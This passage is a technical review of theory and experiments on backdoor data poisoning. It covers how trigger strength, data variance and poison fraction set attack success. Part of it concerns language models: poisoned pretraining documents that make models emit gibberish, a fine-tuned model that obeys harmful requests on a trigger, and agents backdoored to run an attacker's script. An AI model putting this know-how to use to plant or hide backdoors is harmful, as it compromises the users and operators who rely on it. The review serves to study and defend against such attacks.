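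In their image experiments on CIFAR-10, with 5% of the data poisoned, raising the pixel value of a 3-by-3 corner patch from 1 to 30, on a scale up to 255, increased the share of triggered images that received the target label from 51% to 99%. They also compared four published attacks and found that the three more recent ones changed low-variance dimensions more, relative to those dimensions' usual spread, than the simple patch from *BadNets* did. This fits the theory, but the attacks also differ in other ways.

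To isolate the role of variance, Flynn and colleagues assume that the trigger is nearly perpendicular to the difference between the classes, both before and after that difference is multiplied by the covariance matrix. They prove that, for the squared loss in many dimensions, the trigger weight at any given training strength is largest when the trigger points along the lowest-variance direction. Their formula reduces to the two-coordinate result when there are far more examples than dimensions.

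They tested the prediction on ResNet-18 with their airplane and automobile pictures, using directions of different variance as triggers and a trigger strength of 0.5 in both training and testing. Averaged over 25 runs, the attack worked best along low-variance directions. ResNet-18 is nonlinear, so this result extends the finding beyond the linear models covered by the proof.

### A formula that contradicts its description

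Seddik and Seddik appear to say the opposite. They measure the size of a trigger of strength 1, in units of noise, by

T = √(vᵀΣ⁻¹v),

where v is the trigger's unit direction and Σ is the covariance matrix of the clean data within each class. They describe a trigger with a large T as one hidden among the natural variation of the data. For a linear model, they also show that the strength an attacker needs is proportional to 1/T. Together, these statements would make high-variance directions the cheapest for the attacker.

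The formula for T implies that a trigger of a given strength has more effect along a direction in which natural data vary less. If the data have standard deviation σ along v and this direction is uncorrelated with the others, then vᵀΣ⁻¹v = 1/σ² and T = 1/σ. A standard deviation of 0.1 gives T = 10, and one of 2 gives T = 0.5. A trigger along the high-variance direction must therefore be 20 times as strong to have the same effect.

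The two-coordinate model confirms this. When λ = 0, multiplying s_v, the training strength and the test strength all by the same number divides t by that number and leaves every success rate unchanged, so the trigger's size matters only relative to the natural variation. Seddik and Seddik's verbal description of T is therefore wrong, but their formula agrees with the results of Wang and colleagues and Flynn and colleagues.

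### Supplying the missing variation

Since s_v² and λ have the same effect on t, a defender could add random noise along a suspected trigger direction during training. In the two-coordinate model, this penalises the trigger weight without directly penalising the natural one. The defender would need to know the trigger's approximate direction.

Manoj and Blum analyse adversarial training, a more general method in which the learner minimises its error on the training examples when each carries the worst patch from an allowed set. Patched copies of clean source-class examples supply the evidence that was missing along the trigger direction, and they conflict with the poisoned examples. With enough data, the learner either obtains a classifier that resists every allowed patch or finds that the error stays too high and rejects the training set as poisoned. In their experiment on handwritten digits,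 this training error rose with the fraction of poisoned examples.

The method requires the defender to know which patches are possible, and finding the worst one can be computationally hard. The method is also statistically no easier than removing the poison. Manoj and Blum prove that, when the poison fraction is small enough, an algorithm that learns a resistant classifier can be turned into one that filters out enough of the poison, and vice versa.

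## Why a stronger training trigger can leave a weaker backdoor

The attacker chooses the trigger's strength τ in the poisoned training examples, and increasing it can weaken the backdoor. Under maximum-margin training, the trigger weight is 2/τ, so it shrinks as τ grows. Flynn and colleagues study the effect of τ with noisy data, regularisation and a limited number of training examples. When they increase τ and keep the test strength α fixed, the attack success rate rises to a peak and then falls.

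### Two alignments

In their model, the inputs in each class follow a normal distribution, with mean −μ for the source class, mean +μ for the target class, and the same covariance matrix Σ for both. A share p of the whole training set is mislabelled poison, with a trigger of strength τ along the unit vector v. Training minimises the average loss plus the penalty (λ/2)‖θ‖², and the classifier has no bias term.

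Two numbers summarise the trained weights θ. The natural alignment μ·θ is the average natural sum N̄ over source-class inputs, and the trigger alignment v·θ is the trigger weight t. As with fixed weights, the natural features outweigh the trigger on average when αt < N̄, and the attack success rate is Φ((αt − N̄)/σ), where σ is the standard deviation of the score. But here training determines t, N̄ and σ, and all three change with τ.

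### How the trigger weight rises and falls

For the squared loss, as in the two-coordinate model, both alignments have explicit formulas when the trigger is nearly perpendicular to the class difference:

t = Aτ/(B + Cτ²) and N̄ = (D + Eτ²)/(B + Cτ²).

The constants depend on the poison fraction and two other quantities:

| Constant | Value |
|---|---|
| A | ph[1 + 2(1 − p)g] |
| B | 1 + g |
| C | ph[1 + (1 − p)g] |
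| D | (1 − 2p)g |
| E | p(1 − p)gh |

With unlimited data, g = μᵀ(λI + Σ)⁻¹μ and h = vᵀ(λI + Σ)⁻¹v, where I is the identity matrix. A large g means the classes are easy to tell apart, and a large h means clean inputs vary little along the trigger direction. With limited data, the values of g and h change, but the form of the equations does not.

When τ is zero, the poisoned examples are mislabelled source-class examples, and t is zero because nothing shifts them along v. When τ is small, each unit of trigger weight raises a poisoned example's score by only τ. The same weight also adds noise to every example's score, because examples vary naturally along v. Training therefore gives the trigger a small weight and fails to fit most of the poisoned examples. In this range, t grows roughly in proportion to τ.

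When the trigger is strong, a small weight is enough to fit the poisoned examples. Their average score is τt − N̄, which approaches their label, +1, as the training strength τ grows. The trigger weight t must therefore be close to (1 + N̄)/τ, so doubling τ roughly halves t. At a fixed test strength α, the trigger's contribution αt also roughly halves.

t peaks at τ = √(B/C). With unlimited data and no regularisation, this is close to s_v/√p, where s_v is the standard deviation of clean inputs along the trigger direction. Flynn and colleagues prove that the squared loss gives exactly one peak, and that N̄ rises with τ, apart from corrections that vanish in high dimensions. Past the peak, the success rate therefore falls both because t falls and because N̄ rises.

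### An example with numbers

Take unlimited data, an identity covariance matrix, no regularisation, a class average μ of length 1.5, and poison in 5% of the whole training set. Then g = 2.25 and h = 1, and the formulas become

t = 0.26375τ/(3.25 + 0.156875τ²) and N̄ = (2.025 + 0.106875τ²)/(3.25 + 0.156875τ²).

Dividing the second by the first gives the breaking strength for the average source-class input:

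N̄/t = (2.025 + 0.106875τ²)/(0.26375τ).

The table also gives the attack success rate for a test trigger of strength 4 and for one as strong as the training trigger.

| Training strength τ | Trigger weight t | Natural sum N̄ | Breaking strength | Success rate, α = 4 | Success rate, α = τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.077 | 0.626 | 8.1 | 22.8% | 9.8% |
| 2 | 0.136 | 0.632 | 4.6 | 42.1% | 20.8% |
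| 4.4 | 0.185 | 0.651 | 3.5 | 57.3% | 63.4% |
| 10 | 0.139 | 0.671 | 4.8 | 40.4% | 93.8% |
| 20 | 0.080 | 0.678 | 8.5 | 21.7% | 97.7% |

The breaking strength is lowest, at 3.53, when τ is about 4.35. The trigger weight peaks at a slightly higher τ, 4.55, because the natural sum is still rising. Training with a trigger of strength 20 leaves a backdoor about as weak as training with a trigger of strength 1. An attacker whose test trigger is weaker than 3.5 cannot beat the average natural sum with any training strength.

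### How this fits with maximum-margin training

Maximum-margin training gave a breaking strength of τ/2, which grows with τ from the start and has no minimum above zero. The two results agree once the average score of the poisoned examples, M = τt − N̄, enters the formula. Solving for t and dividing gives

N̄/t = τN̄/(N̄ + M).

In the noise-free maximum-margin model, N̄ and M both equal 1 at every training strength, so the breaking strength is always τ/2. With the squared loss and noisy data, M depends on τ. At τ = 1, M is −0.55, so the model still assigns the average poisoned example to the source class. M reaches zero at about τ = 3.6. For very large τ, M approaches 1, N̄ approaches 0.68, and the breaking strength grows as 0.405τ. That slope gets closer to ½ as the class averages move further apart, because N̄ then also approaches 1.

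Unfitted poison therefore causes the high breaking strengths at small τ. The breaking strength of the soft-margin support-vector machine also fell before it rose, for the same reason. An attacker facing a model that fits all the poison should use the weakest training trigger that the model still fits. Regularisation and natural variation along v determine how weak that trigger can be.

### When the test trigger grows too

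The decline disappears if the attacker uses the same trigger strength at test time as in training. In the table, the success rates for α = τ only rise, because the trigger then contributes τt, which grows with τ even as t shrinks.

This helps to explain why earlier theory had not drawn attention to the effect. Granziol and Flynn (2025), in *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning*, took a first step with ridge regression on random data. Their inputs have no natural features at all. The labels are arbitrary, so a clean model gives a triggered input the target label half the time. They let the number of dimensions grow along with the number of examples and derived the distribution of scores on new triggered inputs. As regularisation goes to zero, they give the average score, in this notation, as

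2pτ²/(1 + pτ²).

Solving the least-squares problem directly gives half of this, as do Flynn and colleagues' formulas with μ set to zero. The factor of 2 appears to be a mistake, because the score for a strong trigger should approach the label of +1, not 2. Either version of the score rises with τ and then levels off. Dividing by τ gives a trigger weight proportional to pτ/(1 + pτ²), which rises until τ = 1/√p and then falls. The score doesn't show this fall because the test trigger is as strong as the training trigger, so the weight is multiplied by τ.

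Granziol and Flynn also found that regularisation can help the attacker. In their model, it always lowers the trigger weight, but it also reduces the noise in the score, and the success rate depends on the ratio of trigger weight to noise. With a ratio of dimensions to examples similar to MNIST's and about 1% of the data poisoned, stronger regularisation tended to raise the success rate. They report a similar pattern for a deep network on CIFAR-10 at some learning rates and poison fractions. This goes against Cinà and colleagues' advice to regularise as much as possible, but Granziol and Flynn's model leaves out natural features, which are the main thing regularisation is supposed to favour.

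Seddik and Seddik include natural features and also use the same trigger strength for training and testing. In their linear model, the success rate rises towards a ceiling below 100% as the trigger gets stronger, because a very strong trigger fixes the average score of triggered inputs near 1 but does not remove the noise around that average. For a class average of length 1.5 and very little poison, the ceiling is Φ(3.25/1.5), or 98.5%. In the *Checkerboard* experiments with correctly labelled poison, larger triggers also made attacks stronger, and a stronger trigger at test time made up for a faint one in training.

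A nonlinear model can penalise a mismatch between the two strengths for another reason. Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, analyses kernel ridge regression, which predicts a label from an input's similarity to each training example. If m of n training examples are nearly identical poison, and they dominate the prediction, they change a triggered input's score by

k₀m/(nλ + k₁m),

where k₀ is the similarity between the test input and the poison, and k₁ is the poison's similarity to itself. In a linear model where the trigger is all they share, k₀ = ατ and k₁ = τ². The change is then αpτ/(λ + pτ²), which has the same rise and fall. With a Gaussian kernel, where similarity depends only on distance, k₁ is always 1. If the test input differs from the poison only in its trigger strength, k₀ is largest when α = τ. A much stronger training trigger then fails because the test input no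 longer resembles the poison.

### Logistic loss and other losses

Flynn and colleagues prove that the trigger weight does not keep growing under a family of convex losses that includes the logistic loss. Such growth would be possible in principle because the logistic loss always falls a little as the margin increases, whereas the squared loss penalises a margin above 1.

Their proof compares the pull of the poison with the regularisation penalty. The poison pulls on the trigger weight with a force proportional to pτ times the slope of the loss at the poisoned examples' margins, and the penalty pulls back with a force of λt. For the logistic loss, the slope shrinks exponentially as the margin M grows. Since M is about τt when τ is large, balancing the forces gives, for some constant c, roughly

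Me^{cM} ≤ constant × pτ²/λ.

M can therefore grow no faster than log τ, and t must fall at least as fast as (log τ)/τ. For losses whose slope shrinks more slowly, as 1/M^{1+ε}, t is guaranteed to fall at least as fast as τ^{−ε/(2+ε)}.

With unlimited data, as the trigger strength τ grows, the full weight vector approaches the one that training would produce without the poisoned examples. Adding a trigger weight of 1/√τ to those clean weights raises the poisoned examples' scores by √τ and adds a penalty of λ/(2τ). The poisoned examples' loss and the added penalty both vanish in this limit. A very strong trigger thus lets the model fit the poisoned examples with almost no added penalty, so they barely distort the natural weights.

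These results are weaker than the ones for the squared loss. They show that the trigger weight reaches its maximum at some finite τ, but they do not rule out several peaks. When μ is an eigenvector of Σ, Flynn and colleagues prove that the natural alignment is lower at τ = 0 than in the limit of large τ, but they do not prove that it increases throughout. They also solved the high-dimensional equations numerically for four ratios of dimensions to examples, from 0.2 to 1.1, with training strengths up to 30. For both the logistic and the squared loss, the trigger alignment had a peak and the natural alignment increased.

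### Why clean accuracy rises when data are limited

Flynn and colleagues also found that clean accuracy increases with the training strength. The larger natural alignment cannot explain this by itself, because clean accuracy is Φ(N̄/σ) and multiplying all the natural weights by the same number leaves N̄/σ unchanged.

The explanation needs a closer look at the score's variance. If μ and v are eigenvectors of Σ, then

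σ² = s_μ²N̄²/‖μ‖² + s_v²t² + ζ,

where s_μ is the standard deviation of clean inputs along μ. The last term, ζ, comes from fitting a limited number of examples. Their random quirks leave errors in the weights along every direction, and these errors add noise to the score of each new input. Flynn and colleagues call ζ a noise floor. It scales with the ratio of dimensions to examples and vanishes with unlimited data. When ζ is present, raising N̄ makes the natural signal larger relative to the noise, so accuracy improves.

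To show the difference, the last column of the worked example below uses the same average weights but a ratio of dimensions to examples of 0.32, as in the CIFAR-10 experiments. Without regularisation, ζ is then 0.32/0.68 times the average squared error that would remain with unlimited data.

| Training strength τ | Clean accuracy, unlimited data | Clean accuracy, limited data |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.3% | 84.4% |
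| 1 | 93.0% | 84.4% |
| 4.4 | 91.6% | 84.9% |
| 10 | 92.4% | 86.4% |
| 20 | 93.0% | 87.2% |
| no poison | 93.3% | 87.6% |

With unlimited data, accuracy dips where the trigger weight is large and then recovers, but never exceeds its value at τ = 0. With limited data, accuracy climbs almost to the level of an unpoisoned model.

In their explanation, Flynn and colleagues treat ζ as constant while N̄ rises. In this example ζ also falls, from 0.207 at τ = 0 to 0.146 at τ = 20, because a strong trigger makes the poisoned labels predictable and leaves smaller errors to fit. If ζ had stayed at 0.207, accuracy at τ = 20 would have been only 85.3%, so the drop in the noise floor ζ accounts for more of the gain than the rise in natural alignment N̄.

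The noise floor also pulls attack success rates towards 50%. For a test trigger of strength 4, it raises the success rate at τ = 1 from 22.8% to 30.5% and lowers the rate at τ = 4.4 from 57.3% to 55.5%.

Flynn and colleagues tested how much the noise floor matters on real images by estimating μ and Σ from their airplane and automobile pictures and solving the equations for logistic regression. The natural signal supplied 79.9% of the score's variance and the noise floor 19.7%. Removing the noise floor would make the average clean margin about 12% larger relative to the noise. The paper gives the poison fraction for this calculation as 5% in one place and 10% in another.

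### Experiments on images

The experiments on the airplane and automobile pictures use the set-up described earlier, including the test strength of 0.5. Flynn and colleagues tried 20 evenly spaced training strengths and repeated each run 25 times.

They first trained logistic regression with λ = 10⁻⁴ on the real pictures, and separately on artificial data drawn from normal distributions with the same class averages and covariance. In both cases, as the training trigger got stronger, clean accuracy rose, while trigger alignment and attack success rate peaked and then declined. The real and artificial curves were close to each other and to the theory. Real pictures are far from normally distributed, so this agreement suggests that averages and covariances determine most of the linear classifier's behaviour here.

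They then trained ResNet-18 on the same pictures, with a single output score and a first layer adapted to small images. They trained it for 50 passes through the data, using gradient descent with momentum and a weight decay of 5 × 10⁻⁴, which plays the role of the penalty λ. As the training trigger grew stronger, clean accuracy again rose, and attack success again peaked and then fell. They repeated the logistic-regression and ResNet-18 experiments at test strengths other than 0.5 to check that this pattern did not depend on that choice.

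The ResNet-18 result matches the outcome predicted by the linear theory, but it does not show that the cause is the same. A deep network might also respond less to the test patch because it learned to recognise only a much brighter one, as in the Gaussian-kernel model. Measuring how strongly the network's last layer weights the trigger at each training strength would help distinguish these explanations.

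The experiments cover one pair of classes, one patch and one poison fraction. The strongest training trigger adds about 0.43 to each affected pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. Ordinary image files cap pixel values at 1, so an attacker could not add that much to a corner that shows bright sky. Some real triggers may therefore never be strong enough to pass the peak.

Flynn and colleagues list normally distributed data and linear classifiers as the main limits of their theory, and leave models with several classes and less uniform poisoning to future work. They do not propose a defence. The attacker chooses the trigger's strength in training, so one who knows about the peak can use a weaker trigger.

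## Poison fraction, and models that learn a trigger detector

An attacker who can poison only a few training examples can compensate with a stronger trigger, and how much stronger it must be depends on whether the model can build a feature that detects the trigger. Seddik and Seddik calculate this trade-off for a linear model and for a model with one added nonlinear feature, and find that when poison is rare, attacking the nonlinear model takes a much weaker trigger. They also connect their result to evidence that the number of poisoned documents needed to attack a language model barely grows with the size of its training set. That connection is weaker than it looks, because at a fixed trigger strength, lowering the poison fraction weakens the attack equally in both models.

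### Three clusters of training data

The clean classes are centred on −μ and +μ and the mislabelled poison on −μ + τv, all with the same normally distributed noise, as in Flynn and colleagues' model. But here p is a share of the source class, and the trigger has the same strength τ in training and at test time. Training minimises the average squared loss on unlimited data, with a bias term and no regularisation.

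As before, S is the natural signal and T is the size of a trigger of strength 1, both measured after rescaling the inputs so that the noise has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. A model trained on clean data has accuracy Φ(S). If k independent features each have average size m and noise s, then S = √k·m/s. The formulas below also assume that, after rescaling, the trigger is at right angles to the difference between the classes.

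### The linear model and its 50% threshold

Without poison, least squares gives source-class inputs an average natural sum of

N̄ = S²/(1 + S²).

This is always below 1 because training aims for scores of −1 and +1. When p is small and the trigger is strong, N̄ barely changes, and the trigger contributes

τt = [(1 + 2S²)/(1 + S²)] × e/(e + 2), where e = pτ²T².

Seddik and Seddik call e the trigger energy. It contains τ twice because the trigger weight at first grows in proportion to pτ, and the test trigger multiplies that weight by τ again. The score's noise has standard deviation S/(1 + S²), so the attack success rate is

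Φ(−S + [(1 + 2S²)/S] × e/(e + 2)).

The rate passes 50% when the trigger's contribution equals the average natural sum. Setting (1 + 2S²)e/(e + 2) equal to S² and solving for e gives

e = 2S²/(1 + S²) = 2N̄.

Since N̄ is below 1, the threshold never exceeds 2. The strength the attacker needs for a 50% success rate is therefore below √(2/p)/T, however many natural features there are. With p = 0.01 and T = 1, that limit is 14.1.

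The next table uses these values of p and T, and features whose average size is half their noise.

| Features k | S | Clean accuracy | Strength for 50% success | Strength for 90% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 69.1% | 6.3 | 17.1 |
| 4 | 1 | 84.1% | 10.0 | 25.2 |
| 9 | 1.5 | 93.3% | 11.8 | 25.1 |
| 36 | 3 | 99.9% | 13.4 | 20.4 |
| 100 | 5 | above 99.9% | 13.9 | 17.9 |

Increasing the number of features from 9 to 100 raises the 50% strength by less than a fifth. With fixed weights, the same change would have multiplied the average natural sum by 11. Training shrinks the individual weights as features are added, as it did in the maximum-margin model.

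The trigger strength needed to succeed on 90% of inputs (last column) rises until there are about six of these features, then falls as more are added. To reach that rate, the trigger has to exceed the average natural sum by a margin that covers most of the noise. As with fixed weights, extra features help whichever side has the larger average, which here is the trigger.

### A feature that squares the trigger

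Seddik and Seddik then add one quadratic feature to the linear model. The score becomes

w·x + (β/2)(u·x)² + c,

where u is the direction that the feature responds to and β is its weight. In their main analysis u points along the trigger, after allowing for the noise. Let z be the rescaled amount of an input along that direction. In clean inputs z averages 0, and in poisoned ones it averages τT.

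The quadratic feature gains its advantage in the following steps.

1. The average of z² is 1 in clean inputs and 1 + τ²T² in poisoned ones, so the trigger shifts the squared feature by τ²T².
2. The variance of z² in clean inputs is 2, however strong the trigger is. Making the trigger stronger therefore increases the shift without increasing the noise that clean inputs add.
3. When p is small, least squares gives a feature a weight proportional to p times its shift divided by its variance. For z² that is pτ²T²/2.
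4. At test time the trigger shifts z² by τ²T² again, so the contribution to the score is proportional to pτ⁴T⁴/2.

This is the linear calculation with a larger shift and a slightly larger variance. Replacing e = pτ²T² by pτ⁴T⁴/2 in the linear formula gives Seddik and Seddik's success rate for the quadratic model,

Φ(−S + [(1 + 2S²)/S] × E/(E + 4)), where E = pτ⁴T⁴.

The success rate reaches 50% at E = 4S²/(1 + S²), which is always below 4. The required strength is proportional to p^(−1/4), compared with p^(−1/2) for the linear model. If the poison becomes 100 times rarer, the linear model requires a trigger 10 times as strong, and the quadratic model one about 3.2 times as strong. For S = 1.5 and T = 1, the strengths for a 50% success rate are:

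| Poisoned share of the source class | Linear model | Quadratic model |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11.8 | 4.1 |
| 0.01% | 118 | 12.9 |
| 0.0001% | 1,177 | 40.8 |

These formulas are limits for small p and large τ. At p = 0.01, the exact formulas give success rates within two percentage points of 50% in both cases, so the limits are already accurate.

The linear and quadratic models have the same maximum success rate, which is below 100%. Neither attack changes clean accuracy to first order in p, because the poison shifts the error rates of the two clean classes by equal and opposite amounts. In the quadratic model, but not the linear one, subtracting a strong trigger from an input activates the backdoor almost as well as adding it, because z² is the same for z and −z. A defender could look for this symmetry, although a network with other nonlinear features might not have it.

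### Does training find the trigger direction?

Fixing u along the trigger gives the attacker the best-aligned detector. To test whether ordinary training produces this direction, Seddik and Seddik trained u together with the other weights, with S = 1.5 and 10% of the source class poisoned. The learned direction's cosine with the trigger was 0.95 when τT was 4 and 0.64 when τT was 16. The success rate was within three percentage points of the best achievable with any direction.

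When poison is rare, the quadratic feature can contribute more than the linear part even if it is only partly aligned with the trigger. The cosine between the feature and the trigger must be above roughly p^(1/4), which is 0.32 for p = 0.01 and 0.1 for p = 0.0001. A fixed random direction in a CIFAR-10 image typically has a much smaller cosine with the trigger, so a model with one such feature behaves like the linear model at any realistic poison fraction.

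Seddik and Seddik use the linear model to represent lazy training, in which a network's internal features stay almost fixed, and the quadratic model to represent feature learning. The comparison is fair for a single neuron but less so for a wide network. With d input coordinates, a weighted sum of d(d + 1)/2 squared features in random directions can produce any quadratic function, including the square of the trigger coordinate. A lazy network with that many neurons could therefore form the same detector without changing any feature. For CIFAR-10 images, it would need about 4.7 million neurons and enough data to fit their weights. The p^(−1/4) law comes from having a squared trigger feature available, which feature learning can provide with far fewer neurons.

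The exponent also depends on the feature growing as the square of the trigger. If it grew as the cube, the same steps would give a contribution proportional to pτ⁶ and a required strength proportional to p^(−1/6).

### Experiments with images and with samples that imitate them

Seddik and Seddik measured how the required strength changes with p on artificial data and on three pairs of image classes (the digits 3 and 8, pullovers and coats, and ships and birds). For each pair, they estimated the class averages and the covariance from the images. They then drew 10,000 training examples from normal distributions with those parameters, poisoned between 1% and 36% of the source class, and searched for the strength that gave a success rate of 60% or 90%. As p increased, the required strength fell with a slope of about −1/4 for the quadratic model and −1/2 for the linear one.

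The examples were drawn from normal distributions, so the result confirms that the formulas work with limited data and realistic covariances, but does not test them on real images. The poison fractions are also much higher than those in attacks on large language models. The trigger pointed along the direction of greatest natural variation, which according to the paper's formula is the hardest for the attacker to use.

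They separately trained networks in a lazy and a feature-learning regime. A weaker trigger was enough to backdoor the feature-learning networks at every poison fraction, on the artificial data and on all three image datasets. This supports the general claim that feature learning helps the attacker, but the fitted exponents come from the quadratic and linear models.

With 1% of the source class poisoned and a trigger of strength 1, the success rate on the digits was 97% with feature learning and 15% without it. Clean accuracy was 97% and 85%, respectively. The 15% success rate equals the lazy model's ordinary error rate, so that model had no measurable backdoor. The paper attributes these figures to the quadratic and linear models, but its theory gives the two nearly equal clean accuracy on the same data. The gap in clean accuracy suggests that the figures come from the networks, or that the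 models differed in some other way. The comparison is cleaner on the artificial data, where clean accuracy was 93% for both. With 1% poison and a trigger of strength 5, the success rates there were 70% with feature learning and 33% without it.

### Does this explain a constant number of poisoned documents?

Souly and colleagues trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They used about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, so the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, followed by a trigger string and then several hundred random tokens. The attack succeeded if the model produced gibberish after the trigger and normal text without it. It succeeded at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035%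 of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

Seddik and Seddik present their result as a possible mechanism for this finding. Their theory implies that as poison becomes rarer, the trigger strength an attacker needs rises less than a linear analysis suggests. With a fixed number of poisoned examples, p falls in proportion to 1/n as the dataset size n grows. The required trigger strength then grows as n^(1/4) in the quadratic model and as n^(1/2) in the linear one.

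But Souly and colleagues did not strengthen the trigger for larger models. At a fixed strength, both e and E are proportional to p, so the number of poisoned examples has to grow in proportion to n with or without the quadratic feature. Suppose S = 1.5 and an attack succeeds on 90% of inputs. If p falls by a factor of 22, as it did between the smallest and largest language models, both formulas predict a success rate of 15%, compared with an error rate of 6.7% without any attack.

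Larger models might respond more strongly to the same string, which would raise T and offset the smaller p. Experiments with one model and different amounts of clean data avoid this complication. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo to answer in German when a question contained the trigger, using training sets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. In all three cases, the success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. The formulas predict that a hundredfold fall in p would lower the success rate from 90% to about 8%.

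They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model, to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than the amount of other data. But this is a weaker test of dilution, because the examples that most directly contradicted the poison never outnumbered it. For each poisoned request, they included exactly one harmful request without the trigger, which the model was trained to refuse. The extra clean data were harmless instructions.

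Souly and colleagues looked for simple formulas that fit the success rates. In fine-tuning, the number of poisoned examples needed for a given success rate grew only as log log n, where n is the dataset size. Under the formula for GPT-3.5-turbo, increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises the number needed by about five. In experiments that resumed the pretraining of a 6.9-billion-parameter model, the best formula did not depend on dataset size. They warn that other formulas could fit equally well.

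The trigger's natural variation creates another problem for the least-squares theory. An unusual string almost never occurs in clean text, so T is practically infinite. The formulas then predict the maximum success rate for any p above zero, so a handful of poisoned documents would work as well as 250. The theory can therefore predict either that success depends on the share of poison or that it hardly depends on the amount of poison, but neither prediction gives a threshold between 100 and 250 documents.

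### What could make the count matter

The effect of poisoning on a linear model depends more naturally on the number of poisoned examples, rather than their fraction, when training makes one pass through the data instead of running to the minimum of the loss. Clean examples without the trigger leave the trigger weight t unchanged, while with the logistic loss each poisoned example can raise t by up to the learning rate times τ. The total increase therefore depends on how many poisoned examples the model sees, however many clean ones come between them.

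Regularisation can have the same effect if training sums the loss over all examples instead of averaging it, as in the earlier soft-margin case, where the trigger weight could not exceed Cqτ.

Some of Souly and colleagues' experiments fit the one-pass account. When they lowered the learning rate for GPT-3.5-turbo by a factor of 16, the number of poisoned examples required for 80% success rose from 20 to 90. The account predicts an increase, though its simplest version predicts a 16-fold increase rather than the observed 4.5-fold. Poisoned examples were also less effective individually when each batch contained more of them. Souly and colleagues suggest that the model needs a certain number of successive training steps on poisoned data, and a dense batch uses up many examples in one step.

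After the poison stopped, clean pretraining slowly weakened the backdoor, and a long run of clean fine-tuning reduced its success rate almost to zero. The weighted sum could reproduce this only if a penalty shrank t or the trigger partly overlapped with ordinary text.

### Later evidence on count and share

*SilentCall* (2026) examines hidden backdoors in tool-using language model agents. It reports 161 fine-tuning runs on Qwen3-4B, with 25 to 3,181 poisoned examples and 795 to 3,181 clean ones, and counts a backdoor as installed when the attack success rate is at least 90%. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached that level, even when 49% of the data was poisoned, and success became common from about 1,000. Success showed no steady trend with poison fraction. These results suggest that a high poison fraction cannot make up for too few poisoned examples. They are weaker evidence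 that a backdoor survives any amount of dilution, because the amount of clean data varied only fourfold.

In that experiment, the clean data mainly kept the backdoor hidden. When there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of 36 successfully backdoored models showed the behaviour on at most 2% of inputs without the trigger. The German experiments in *Homeopathic Learning* also suggest that the number of poisoned examples matters, since the same poison fraction could give a high success rate in a large training set and zero in a small one.

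A constant count of about 250 does not apply to every behaviour. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried to make command-line agents download and run an attacker's script. They poisoned only the pretraining data, then trained the models further on clean data to turn them into agents. The more effective trigger was a file path containing a particular company's name. They counted an attack as successful if at least one of 32 attempts produced the malicious command. With 0.1% of the pretraining data poisoned, the success rate was 13.1% for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, 51.9% for 1.7 billion and 92.7% for 4 billion.

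Success fell sharply as the poison became rarer, although the largest model still occasionally produced the command when poison made up only 0.0005% of the data. At the 0.1% rate, the poison came to about 100 million tokens, compared with 420,000 in the 250 documents used by Souly and colleagues. The behaviour was more complicated and had to survive much more clean training, and either could explain the difference. Because all three models were trained on the same 100 billion tokens, the experiment cannot separate the effect of the amount of poison from the effect of its share of the data.

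### A convolutional network in which features compete

Li and Liu (2024), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Backdoor Poisoning Attacks in Convolutional Neural Networks*, follow a nonlinear network through training instead of solving for its final weights. Each input has several patches. One contains a natural feature, chosen at random from K orthogonal features, with a sign that gives the class, and the others contain noise. The attacker replaces a noise patch with a trigger v in q of the n training examples and changes the labels of those examples, so the poison fraction p = q/n is now a share of the whole training set.

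The network's first layer measures how much each patch overlaps with a set of learned patterns, and its second layer adds up the responses. A response is proportional to the cube of the overlap when the overlap is small and grows linearly when it is large. If a pattern already overlaps slightly with a feature, training therefore increases that overlap faster and faster.

If the natural features have length 1, the theorem's central condition is

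q‖v‖² ≫ n/K, or equivalently pK‖v‖² ≫ 1.

The symbol ≫ means that the left side exceeds the right by a factor that grows without limit as the problem gets larger. Under this condition, gradient descent reaches both high clean accuracy and a high attack success rate, with probability approaching 1 in high dimensions. A companion theorem shows that the same network ignores the trigger when trained on clean data.

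The theorem also assumes that the trigger is orthogonal to the natural features, that poisoned examples are a vanishing share of the data, and that the trigger is no larger than the main noise. It requires far more dimensions than examples, and enough examples to learn all K features.

Li and Liu describe training as a race. Each natural feature appears in about n/K examples, while the trigger appears in q. Up to logarithmic factors, the numbers of training steps that the network takes to learn them are in the ratio

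(steps for natural features)/(steps for the trigger) ≈ pK‖v‖³.

When the ratio is large, the network learns the trigger first, and the trigger continues to outweigh the natural feature. Having more natural features helps the attacker because each one becomes rarer in the training data.

This seems to reverse the result for fixed weights, where extra features protected the model, but k and K count different things. In the earlier models, all k features appear in every input and their contributions add up. In Li and Liu's model, each input contains only one of the K features, so a larger K makes the data more varied without giving any single input more evidence. For example, wings, tails and engines together protect the model if every airplane picture shows all three, but not if each picture shows only one.

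The theorem's condition also gives a different trade-off between poison fraction and trigger strength. At fixed K, the required trigger size is proportional to p^(−1/2), while the simpler comparison of training times gives p^(−1/3). This network learns its features, so the exponent of −1/4 is not a general property of feature learning. However, the theorem only shows that the condition is sufficient, so weaker triggers might also work.

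For a fixed trigger and a fixed K, the condition again requires a constant share of poison, but the attacks in Li and Liu's experiments seem closer to needing a constant number of poisoned images. Li and Liu trained networks to distinguish the digit 0 from 5 and airplanes from birds, with poison fractions from 1% to 10% in steps of one percentage point. The table shows the smallest number of poisoned images that gave a success rate above 95%.

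| Training images | Digits | Airplanes and birds |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | more than 200 | 80 |
| 4,000 | 160 | 120 |
| 6,000 | 180 | 180 |
| 8,000 | 160 | 160 |
| 10,000 | 200 | 100 |

They interpret the falling poison fraction as support for their condition, but keeping the fraction constant would have required two and a half times as many poisoned images in a training set of 10,000 as in one of 4,000. The number of passes through the data was the same for every set size, so the networks probably also trained for more steps on the larger sets, which could have made the same number of poisoned images more effective.

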